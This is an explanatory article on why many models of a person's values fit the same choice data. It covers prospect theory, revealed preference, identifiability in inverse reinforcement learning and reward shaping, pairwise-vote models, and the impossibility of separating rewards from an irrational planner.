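# Underdetermination in modelling human decisions: when many models fit the same behavioural data

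## What a model of a person's values tries to capture

A model of a person's values is a formal description of what that person wants. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers usually build such models by recording a person's choices and inferring what wants would explain them. Often several sets of wants explain the same choices equally well, which philosophers of science call underdetermination.

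A person who pays $4 for a 10% chance of winning $25 pays $1.50 more than the ticket's average return of $2.50. The lottery comes from an experiment in Oprea's *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024). Subjects saw 100 boxes, ten holding $25 and ninety holding nothing, and put a dollar value on a random draw. On average, they valued the draw at more than $2.50.

Someone might pay $4 because they like risk, or because they treat a one-in-ten chance as if it were larger. They may also have misread the question or clicked at random to get to the end. Misreading is plausible here. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, a re-analysis of Oprea's data, reports that 75% of the subjects made errors on the questions that checked their understanding of the task. Anyone who wants to help the buyer needs to know which explanation is right, because a buyer who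 likes risk would be glad of a second ticket at the same price, while one who misread the question would rather have the money back.

### From wants to choices

Models of choice separate what a person wants from how those wants lead to behaviour. Utility is a number that represents how much the person wants an outcome. For sequences of choices the usual word is reward, and a reward function assigns a number to each outcome along the way. The planner, which includes the person's errors and biases, turns those numbers into a policy, the rule for what the person does in each situation. The planner's last step is a choice rule, a formula that turns differences in utility into the probability of choosing each option. Noise is the variation in choices that the model attributes to chance.

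A taste for risk is part of the buyer's utilities. Overweighting small chances and misreading the question most naturally belong to the planner, and a random click is noise. A modeller who sees only the purchase can move the explanation from one part to another without fitting the data any worse.

A common choice rule is the softmax rule, which economists call logit. It gives the probability of choosing option *a* as

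P(*a*) = exp(β·U(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·U(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer, *a* included, and β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person picks blindly. As β grows, the person takes the better option more and more reliably. Suppose the buyer has no taste for risk at all, so that the ticket has a utility of 2.5 and the $4 a utility of 4, and let β be 1. The probability of buying is then 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. Nearly one such person in five would buy the ticket while preferring, by the model's own numbers, to keep the money.

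Real choices contain a lot of noise. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students put cash values on lotteries in three sessions several days apart, and repeated six of the lotteries. The correlation between a student's values for the repeated lotteries in successive sessions averaged only 0.55 across the students.

### Expected utility and prospect theory

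Most of the models that researchers fit to data of this sort come from two theories of choice under risk. In expected utility theory, the utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The buyer's attitude to risk therefore depends entirely on the curve relating utility to money. If utility is proportional to money, the ticket is worth $2.50 and only noise explains the purchase. If utility grows faster than money, the large prize counts for more. If we set *u*(*x*) = *x*^*a* and treat the purchase as a choice between $4 for certain and the ticket, the ticket has the higher expected utility when *a* exceeds about 1.26.

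Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first published in 1979, changes what people value and how they weigh it. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. They also replace each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small chances and too low for moderate and large ones. The 1992 version gives these ideas a definite form. For gains, the value of an amount *x* is *x*^0.88. For a loss of the same size it is −2.25 times *x*^0.88. The weight on a probability *p* of a gain is

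*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

These numbers are medians over the 25 students. The theory transforms cumulative probabilities for lotteries with several prizes, but when a lottery offers one prize and nothing otherwise, its value is *w*(*p*) times the value of the prize.

For the $25 ticket, the formula turns a 10% chance into a weight of about 0.186. If the buyer valued money in proportion to its amount, that weight would make the ticket worth $4.66. The slight flattening of the value curve lowers this to $3.70, which is the ticket's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values as highly as the lottery. That is thirty cents below the price, a gap that a little noise would close. The students' actual answers were higher than the formula's values. The median student valued a 10% chance of $50 at $9, which is 18% of the prize, and 18% of $25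 is $4.50. Someone who pays $4 for the ticket is therefore behaving much like the typical subject of 1992.

The same weights produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern: people seek risk when the chance of a gain is small or the chance of a loss is large, and avoid it in the opposite cases. They found the whole pattern in 22 of the 25 students. Their equations do not settle whether the weights reflect what people want or errors they make. Oprea uses "preferences" only for the ranking of lotteries that matters to a person's welfare, and calls a choice that departs from that ranking a mistake.

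### Where underdetermination comes from

A choice cannot test a utility function in isolation, because predicting the choice requires other assumptions too. In prospect theory, a prediction needs a value curve, a weighting curve and a choice rule. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, combined twenty published candidates for these three parts into 256 versions of the theory. When one version predicts badly, any of its parts may be at fault. Tversky and Kahneman, who developed the theory, warned that testing it with a particular formula for the curves also tests the formula.

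The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the same problem in physics at the start of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his argument that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not what. When astronomers found Uranus off its predicted course, they kept Newton's theory and supposed there was an unseen planet, which led them to discover Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but that planet did not exist. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough of their others, though in practice they prefer the change that disturbs their beliefs least. Similarly, a modeller convinced that the ticket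 buyer dislikes risk can keep that belief by attributing every purchase to noise. After fifty purchases in a row this explanation would look absurd, but it would still be strictly consistent with the data.

Sometimes the only problem is that the data are too few or too noisy. In the encyclopedia's textbook example, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but leaves several baskets possible, and the receipt would show which one the shopper bought. For the lottery, a longer series of offers at different prices would supply the missing evidence. A person who clicks at random will buy as often at $10 as at $1, whereas someone who likes risk will buy less often as the price rises.

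More data of the same kind does not always help distinguish between models. An experimenter might vary the prize but keep the chance of winning it at 10%. One buyer has the utility function *x*^1.26 and weighs probabilities correctly. Another values money in proportion to its amount but treats a 10% chance as though it were 16%. Without noise, both will pay up to 16% of the prize, whether it is $25 or $25,000, and a thousand such offers would not tell them apart. The two models are observationally equivalent: they predict the same data in the setting observed. A new setting may separate them. Offered a 50% chance of $25, the first buyer would pay up to about $14.40. The second would pay less than $12.50, provided that this buyer gives a 50% chance a weight below one half, as all 25 students did in 1992. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that theories are equivalent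 relative to the instruments and background assumptions of the day, and that new instruments or assumptions can distinguish between them.

Doubling all of a person's utilities and adding a constant doesn't change any of expected utility theory's predictions about which lottery the person prefers, so choices between lotteries can't be used to tell the two sets of utilities apart. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, regard this particular ambiguity as harmless unless someone wants to use the numbers to compare how satisfied two people are.

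The remaining source is harder to guard against, because nobody has thought of the rival model. The philosopher Kyle Stanford bases this worry on the history of science. The evidence that once supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported Newton's, but nobody in Aristotle's time could compare the two because Newton's did not exist yet. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have unknown rivals of the same kind. Many philosophers don't see this as a reason to suspend belief, and Philip Kitcher replies that he will consider a rival once someone produces it. For lottery choices, rivals are not hard to produce. An analyst who considers only expected utility has to conclude that anyone who regularly buys the ticket loves risk, and prospect theory offers a second explanation. Oprea has since proposed a third, that people misvalue lotteries because working out their worth is laborious,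 and it fits much of the pattern found in the older experiments. Comparing the first two theories would not have revealed it.

### Summaries of behaviour and claims about causes

A model can fit a person's purchases without predicting what they would do if something changed. "This person buys one-in-ten tickets priced below 18% of the prize" is a descriptive model, which summarises a pattern in behaviour without explaining what produces it. A causal model represents the process that produces the behaviour, so it can predict the effect of changing part of that process. For example, making the question clearer will end the buying if the buyer misread it, but not if the buyer likes risk. The descriptive model fits every purchase so far, but it can't predict which of these will happen.

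The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates underdetermination with an example about video games. Suppose children who play violent games are more aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may lead to both. A strong correlation fits all three accounts, but taking the games away would reduce the aggression only if the first is true.

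An ordinary utility function also can't record that a person wants one thing for the sake of another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A utility function can record that she ranks being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, and being free of flu above having it, but not that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid flu. Someone would need to know this to predict whether she would still want the injection after learning that she was already immune.

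Fitting past choices is also a weaker achievement than predicting new ones. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so a modeller with enough freedom can always find one that matches the recorded choices. Those curves differ elsewhere, and a new choice can rule some of them out. Philosophers call fitting known facts "accommodation", and they dispute how much less it should count than prediction.

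In 2020 notes on human values, G Gordon Worley III, who writes on AI alignment, wrote that noise makes many models consistent with the same data, and that it is hard to know whether a model is right when its authors mostly explain and seldom predict. Worley also asked whether a model of values is descriptive or causal. The model in the notes identifies values with valence (how good or bad a state or thought feels, or the brain judges it to be), and Worley wanted it to be both descriptive and causal.

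### Revealed preference and mentalism

Some economists would reply that there is nothing behind the choices for a causal model to find. On the strong revealed-preference view, a preference is just a pattern in what a person chooses. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a version of this view in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They argued that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. On this view, saying that the ticket buyer overweights small chances just summarises which tickets the buyer takes.

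Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real states of a person that cause the person's choices. Dietrich and List defend this view by separating two claims that the phrase "revealed preference" conflates: that economists may use only choices as evidence, and that only choices exist for economics to describe. A mentalist can accept the first claim and reject the second, much as archaeologists study pots to learn about the people who used them. Physicists accept electrons because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that economists should likewise provisionally accept preferences and beliefs, because the best theories of choice require something that plays their role.

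That argument is a reason to believe that people have preferences of some sort. It is less useful for deciding which preferences a given person has, because it relies on there being a best theory from which to infer them, and for the ticket buyer, several theories could still be the best one.

Some positions fall between the two camps. A standing objection to revealed preference is that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. De Font-Reaulx describes a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that the objection establishes only a limited mentalism, which concerns how the theorist describes the options. If the man's option is described as "the can he took for tuna", his preference can still be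 a pattern of choice. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects both standard readings and treats preferences as belief-dependent dispositions that different underlying mechanisms can produce. If Guala is right, two people could share a preference for the ticket even though quite different processes led them to buy it. A modeller could then be confident of the preference without knowing the mechanism, which is enough for some purposes but not for predicting the effect of a clearer question.

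Underdetermination is a bigger problem for mentalists than for revealed-preference theorists. Both work with short, noisy records, and both can mispredict the next choice. But suppose two models predict the same choices in every situation a person could face. A strict revealed-preference theorist treats them as one model written in two ways, so there is nothing left to find out. A mentalist thinks they are conflicting descriptions of the person and that at most one is true, but observing more choices cannot show which.

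In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large apple is gone. No single ranking of the apples yields both choices. The guest may have an elaborate preference that depends on which other apples are available, or may simply want the biggest apple but be too polite to take the biggest on the plate. Dietrich and List point out that these accounts can match on every observed choice and still differ in what the guest would say if asked, or in what they imply for new situations. They advise researchers to also consider verbal reports, psychological data and new kinds of choice.

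A strict revealed-preference theorist doesn't have to separate what a person values from their mistakes, because on this view a preference is only a pattern of choice. The person who paid $4 for the ticket preferred the ticket, and it makes no sense to ask whether the purchase was a mistake. But anyone deciding whether to offer that person another ticket or a refund has to ask that question.

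## Work out what choices cannot reveal, however many there are

A modeller can work out, before collecting any data, which questions about a person's wants no number of choices will answer. The modeller assumes that the planner is known and that an endless record shows exactly how often the person picks each option in each situation. The next step is to find every reward function that would produce those frequencies. The answer to a question is identified if and only if all of these reward functions imply the same answer. In practice the planner is unknown too, which makes the ambiguity worse.

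### Choices fix differences in value

Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing *a* over *b* is

log(P(*a*) / P(*b*)) = β·(U(*a*) − U(*b*)).

The buyer takes the $4 lottery ticket 18% of the time, so the log odds of taking it are about −1.5. With β at 1, utilities of 2.5 and 4 fit this, and 102.5 and 104 fit equally well. If the modeller doesn't know β, a gap of 3 with β at 0.5 fits too. Choices therefore reveal gaps in value only relative to the size of the noise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of fixing the noise at 1 and reporting rewards in those units.

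Noise helps here, because a person who never made mistakes would refuse the ticket every time, which would show that the ticket was worth less than $4 but not how much less. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a noiseless chooser's behaviour even fits a reward function that is the same everywhere, because every action is then equally good.

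For a single choice, knowing the differences in value between options is often enough, but it is less useful when one choice determines what the person can choose next.

### Choices that lead to other choices

Economists call models of such sequences dynamic discrete choice, and machine-learning researchers call the task of recovering the rewards inverse reinforcement learning. According to a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new policy, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train machines from human demonstrations. One group of economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences to predict the effects of lowering Denmark's tax on new cars, a tax that had hardly ever changed. Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million trips.

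In economists' standard model, a person always takes the best option but responds to passing influences that the analyst can't see. In machine-learning researchers' standard model, the person gets a bonus for varying their choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models are equivalent. Both lead to the same softmax probabilities, so no record of choices can show which assumption is true.

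In either version, the person is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, and moves to a new state *s′*, possibly by chance. The value of the action is

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + δ·E[V(*s′*)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, V(*s′*) is the value of carrying on from the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The person applies the softmax rule to Q. An endless record fixes the differences in Q between the actions available in each state. It does not show how much of a difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

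### Reward shaping

Programmers who train machines by reward sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning, which they call reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state any number at all, Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then add to the reward for each step

δ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

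The extra rewards don't change the best course of action. On a path that starts in state *s*₀ and moves to *s*₁, the first step adds δ·Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second step comes one period later, so its −Φ(*s*₁) is multiplied by δ and cancels the δ·Φ(*s*₁) from the first. The same cancellation happens at every later step, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). This changes the value of every plan from *s*₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A softmax chooser's probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between the Q values in a state, and the extra rewards shift all of those values equally. If the next state is random, the average potential replaces Φ(next state).

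Ng and colleagues also showed that, for someone who knows nothing about the environment, no other kind of addition is safe, apart from rescaling all the rewards. In economics, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) reached a closely related result in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, which showed exactly what choices leave undetermined in a two-period model. An analyst who fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and the present and future value of one reference option can recover every other utility from the data. Different values for those quantities give different utilities that all fit the data.

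For softmax choosers with no final period, Cao and colleagues described every reward function that fits a given policy in a given environment. Any two of them differ by a potential. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* rewards to find, but the choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so each state supplies only *k* − 1 independent facts. This leaves one undetermined number in each state, which is the potential.

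### Two people who behave alike

Suppose people live in two towns, A and B, and each year a person either stays or moves to the other town. The discount factor is 0.9. The first person gets a reward of 1 for each year that starts in B and 0 for each year that starts in A, whether they stay or move. We then assign A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward. Staying in B adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which cancels the original 1. Moving from B to A adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which lowers the original 1 to −9.

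| | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The first person likes being in B, while the second gets nothing from living there but loves arriving and hates leaving. With β at 1, each of them chooses B 71% of the time, whether they start the year in A or in B.

Now suppose the landlords of B start evicting everyone who asks to stay, so that "stay" in B also sends the person to A. Both actions in B now bring the first person a reward of 1 and a year in A, so this person picks each half the time. The second person still loses 9 by choosing to leave and nothing by asking to stay, and asks to stay more than 99.9% of the time. In A, the first person now moves to B 64% of the time, because stays there are now short. The second person does so 99% of the time, because they can collect the 9 for arriving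 over and over without ever choosing to leave.

This result depends on whether the second person's penalty is for choosing to leave B or for ending up outside it. If they hate ending up outside B, however that happens, an eviction also carries a penalty of 9. Both actions in B are then equally good again, and the two people go on behaving alike. The guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved covers this case, because it holds in every environment provided the added reward depends on where the person actually goes. The modeller who wrote down −9 for "leave B" had no evidence about which version was right, because until the evictions nobody had left B without choosing to.

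### When people notice some differences more than others

Many researchers learn what people value by showing them two items at a time and asking which is better. The usual analysis, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a score and applies the softmax rule with the same β for every pair. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) lets β vary from pair to pair and calls it attention. The log odds of a vote are then attention times the gap in value, plus a default. The default is any pull towards one item unrelated to its value, such as the effect of its position on the screen.

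Without defaults, the votes on a pair depend only on the product of attention and the gap. An attention of 0.5 with a gap of 2 gives the same product as an attention of 2 with a gap of 0.5, so the better item wins 73% of the votes either way. An even split may mean that the items are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way the voters didn't notice. Xing shows that if defaults are unrestricted, every possible set of item values fits every possible set of votes. If there are no defaults, any set of item values fits as long as the majority in each pair favours the item with the higher value. Neither more votes nor a more flexible model resolves this ambiguity.

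A fitted model can rank items wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People find A hard to compare with B or C, so A wins each of those comparisons only 60% of the time. They find B against C easy, and B wins 88% of the time. The log odds are about 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score, so A's lead over C should equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 2.4, but the observed lead is 0.4. The fit spreads this mismatch over the three pairs, and B's big win over C lifts B above A, even though A is the best item and won both of its comparisons.

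A modeller can test for this kind of failure because, if single scores explain the votes, the log odds around any loop of items must sum to zero, apart from sampling error. Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In simulations where single scores produced the votes, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and was rarely as large as in the real data (*p* = 0.008).

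The departure is real but small. The best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and part of that loss is sampling noise. Uneven attention is only one possible cause. The votes pool many visitors and questions, and combined votes can look cyclic even if each person has consistent scores. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to *p* = 0.06.

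Passing the test would not have shown that the scores measure value either. Suppose voters attend equally to every pair but are biased towards short answers. If the bias works like a fixed bonus for each answer, one score per answer will fit the votes perfectly, but that score will be the answer's value plus its bonus for brevity.

### Which predictions survive

A modeller often doesn't need the whole reward function. In the two towns, someone who only wants to predict next year's moves under the present rules can use either set of rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general test, under which an ambiguity matters if it changes what the modeller intends to compute from the rewards.

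For economists this is usually a counterfactual, a prediction of what people would do if something changed. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which counterfactuals have the same answer under every reward function that fits. The answer is the same for a fixed payment or charge set in advance. It is also the same for removing an option, provided that the remaining options still lead where they led before. The answer generally depends on the reward function if the change affects where actions lead, as the evictions showed. Except in special cases, it also depends on the reward function if some of the rewards change by a percentage, or if one group of people is given another group's rewards.

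The two towns illustrate the difference between a fixed and a percentage change in reward. Suppose the government pays 1 to anyone who leaves B. The payment adds the same amount to both people's rewards, which still differ by the same potential, so the two people respond identically. Now suppose the government instead multiplies the reward for leaving by 0.9, believing that the reward is negative and that this will cut the penalty by a tenth. The second person's reward goes from −9 to −8.1, and their chance of leaving in a given year rises from 29% to 43%. The first person's reward for a year that ends in leaving falls from +1 to +0.9, and their chance of leaving drops to 27%.

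Kalouptsidi and colleagues found errors of the same kind in a simulated market. A firm decides each year whether to operate. It pays a cost to enter, pays a fixed cost while it is open, and receives a scrap value when it closes. Researchers cannot work out all three amounts from the firm's choices, so they usually set one to zero. The table gives the chance that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

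| | Entry cost | Scrap value | No subsidy | Fixed subsidy of 0.9 | Entry cost cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 9 | 10 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 0 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 120 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

All three models fit the firm's behaviour perfectly and predict the same effect from the fixed subsidy. For the percentage cut, one model predicts that entry will fall slightly, because its estimated entry cost is negative and a cut therefore makes entry less attractive. Another predicts that nearly every firm will enter.

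The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. An earlier model of farmers' planting decisions had set some of the costs of changing land use to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land prices as extra evidence and rejected that assumption. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response of planting to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

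If a counterfactual's effect on welfare is identified, so is its effect on behaviour, but the reverse is not always true. Both effects are identified for fixed payments and, as van der Laan and colleagues show, for a comparison between two ways of acting in an unchanged environment. For both people, starting in A, moving to B and staying there for good is worth 9 more than never moving. The potential lowers the value of the two plans equally, so it does not affect the difference between them. A modeller could therefore tell either person how much worse off a habit of staying in A had made them by their own standards, without knowing whether they like being in B or arriving there. That estimate still relies on the assumed planner and is still measured in the units of the noise.

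A person's beliefs can be as ambiguous as their desires. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent whose aim is known but whose understanding of cause and effect is not. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how patients do on each one and how these outcomes correlate with blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug is keeping high. Two causal models fit all the data the system has learned from. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system relies on can't predict which treatment it will choose.

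In other cases the observer can rule out an option. Bellot and colleagues derive a formula that uses only quantities an observer could measure and shows when one option is worse than another in every causal model consistent with the data. It tends to give an answer when the new condition was already common in the old data. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the observer knows only that something about a variable will change, not how it will change, past behaviour can't rule out any option.

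Rewards can also be bounded in this way. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, computes the range of answers to a question that the data allow, then narrows it with mild assumptions. Even a wide range may be enough for someone deciding on a policy if every value in it is an increase.

### What it costs to get a single answer

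Modellers who need one reward function have to add an assumption or find a different kind of evidence. The most common assumption in economics fixes the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. Magnac and Thesmar showed that this is enough to identify a single reward function if the value fixed for that action includes future rewards as well as the present one. Kang calls this a normalisation, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. The assumption doesn't affect how well the model fits the choices, but the simulated firms show that it can change the model's predictions.

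Another common assumption is that rewards depend only on the state a person is in, not on what they do there. This fixes the rewards up to a constant, provided that different actions lead to sufficiently different places. In the two towns, each of these assumptions produces a single but different answer. A modeller who sets the reward for staying to zero in both towns gets the second person's rewards exactly, and concludes that everyone who behaves this way loves arriving in B. A modeller who makes rewards depend only on the town gets the first person's rewards, and concludes that they all love being in B. Both conclusions fit the records perfectly, so the modeller needs a reason from outside the records to choose an assumption, such as an option that really does bring the person nothing.

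Assuming a particular formula for the rewards can also help, provided the formula is correct. For instance, if the analyst knows how a firm's profits depend on demand, the firm's response to more volatile demand is identified even though its entry cost is not.

Where possible, it is safer to observe behaviour under the same rewards in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant. The evictions created a second environment for the two towns, so the first year in which someone in B had to choose between "stay" and "leave" would be strong evidence about which kind of person they were. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to two people in different environments,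 but this works only if they have the same reward function, which is a lot to assume. Observing one person in both environments requires assuming that their wants did not change along with their circumstances.

All these results assume the discount factor is known, but choices in a single environment don't reveal it either. Magnac and Thesmar note that any model of a person who looks ahead has an observationally equivalent model of a person who doesn't. In the two-town example, the equivalent would be a third person with a discount factor of 0, who gets 0.9 for moving to B or staying there and nothing for the other two actions. This person also chooses B 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that nobody looks ahead.

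## Separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it

The evictions in the two towns could show which person loved B only because the modeller already knew how each person turned rewards into choices (their planner). Nobody knows this about real people, who forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that when the planner is also unknown, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

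### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

Suppose Ruth's policy π is to drink tea every morning and wine every night. Her planner *p* turns her reward function *R* into π, and an observer has to infer *p* and *R* from π. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer already knows π exactly, as a modeller with an endless record would. A planner and a reward function are compatible with π if *p*(*R*) = π.

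For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. With a suitable planner, Ruth would drink wine every night whether she loved it, hated it or didn't care about it. Her behaviour also rules out only the few planners that don't produce π for any reward function.

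A second environment doesn't solve this problem, although it did for the two towns. That method requires a known planner that stays the same when the surroundings change, and an unknown planner might follow different rules in each place.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. For Ruth, the pairs look like this:

| Planner | Tea in the morning | Wine in the morning | Tea at night | Wine at night |
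|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what Ruth does, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All three pairs predict every drink correctly, but they imply different ways of helping Ruth. Someone who believed the greedy pair would keep her supplied with wine in the evenings, a believer in the anti-greedy pair would try to stop her from having either of her usual drinks, and a believer in the indifferent pair would see no reason to do anything. A more believable explanation is that wine spoils Ruth's sleep and she would be better off with tea at night, but she gives too little weight to how she will feel the next day. This explanation fits the record no better than the three pairs do.

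A similar method works for noisy behaviour. If Ruth drinks tea on 90% of mornings and wine on the rest, a modeller can set the reward for each drink to the logarithm of the fraction of mornings she chooses it, which is −0.11 for tea and −2.30 for wine. The softmax rule with β at 1 then predicts tea on exactly 90% of mornings. Rawat and Rust note that this method fits any softmax chooser perfectly, even in sequences of choices, although the rewards it produces generally differ from the true ones.

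### What a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm from a wrong guess by regret, which is the reward a person loses because a helper didn't act in the best possible way. If the helper follows policy *h* and the person's reward function is *R*, the regret is

Reg(*h*, *R*) = Vmax(*R*) − V(*h*, *R*),

where V(*h*, *R*) is the total reward that *h* brings on average and Vmax(*R*) is the most that any policy could bring. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for a closely related problem, that every policy *h* satisfies

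max over *R* of Reg(*h*, *R*) ≥ ½ · (max over *h′* and *R* of Reg(*h′*, *R*)).

Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its actions are at least half as bad as the worst thing any helper could do to anyone. Every reward function is compatible with Ruth's behaviour, so watching her does not reduce this risk.

The bound follows from comparing a reward function with its negative. If *h* earns *v* under *R*, it earns −*v* under −*R*. Its regret is the best possible total under *R* minus *v* for *R*, and *v* minus the worst possible total under *R* for −*R*. The two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst totals, so at least one is half that gap or more.

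For example, suppose the helper has to pour Ruth either tea or wine, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible loss is 2, which happens if the helper pours tea when Ruth rates tea at −1 and wine at 1. A helper who always pours tea risks that loss. A helper who tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no policy has a better worst case.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

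When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that writes them out, called their Kolmogorov complexity.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get Ruth's policy from it with one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
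2. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate pair, such as "give 1 for doing this, then pick the largest number". The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. A sensible pair has to contain more than the policy, because it also says how much of each action is a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to say how strong it is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

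Preferring simpler models also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its negative. It takes very little extra code to reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. A person who pursues *R* fairly well is therefore about as simple to describe as one who pursues −*R* extremely badly.

Parts of this argument are only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of Ruth's behaviour is just "0". Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as picking the largest number are short to write. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

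They also treat programs as equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some constant, and this can hide a large difference in probability. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a program 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. All compatible pairs predict Ruth's behaviour equally well, so no observation of her will change those odds. A preference for simplicity might therefore strongly favour one pair because of the choice of programming language rather than anything about Ruth.

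The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "reasonable" if it matches human judgements about what is rational, and nobody knows how to write those judgements down. They argue that the judgements contain information that isn't in the behaviour, because people who see the same behaviour judge it differently. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. Their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. If someone found one, the third step would fail,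 but the problem of telling *R* from −*R* would remain.

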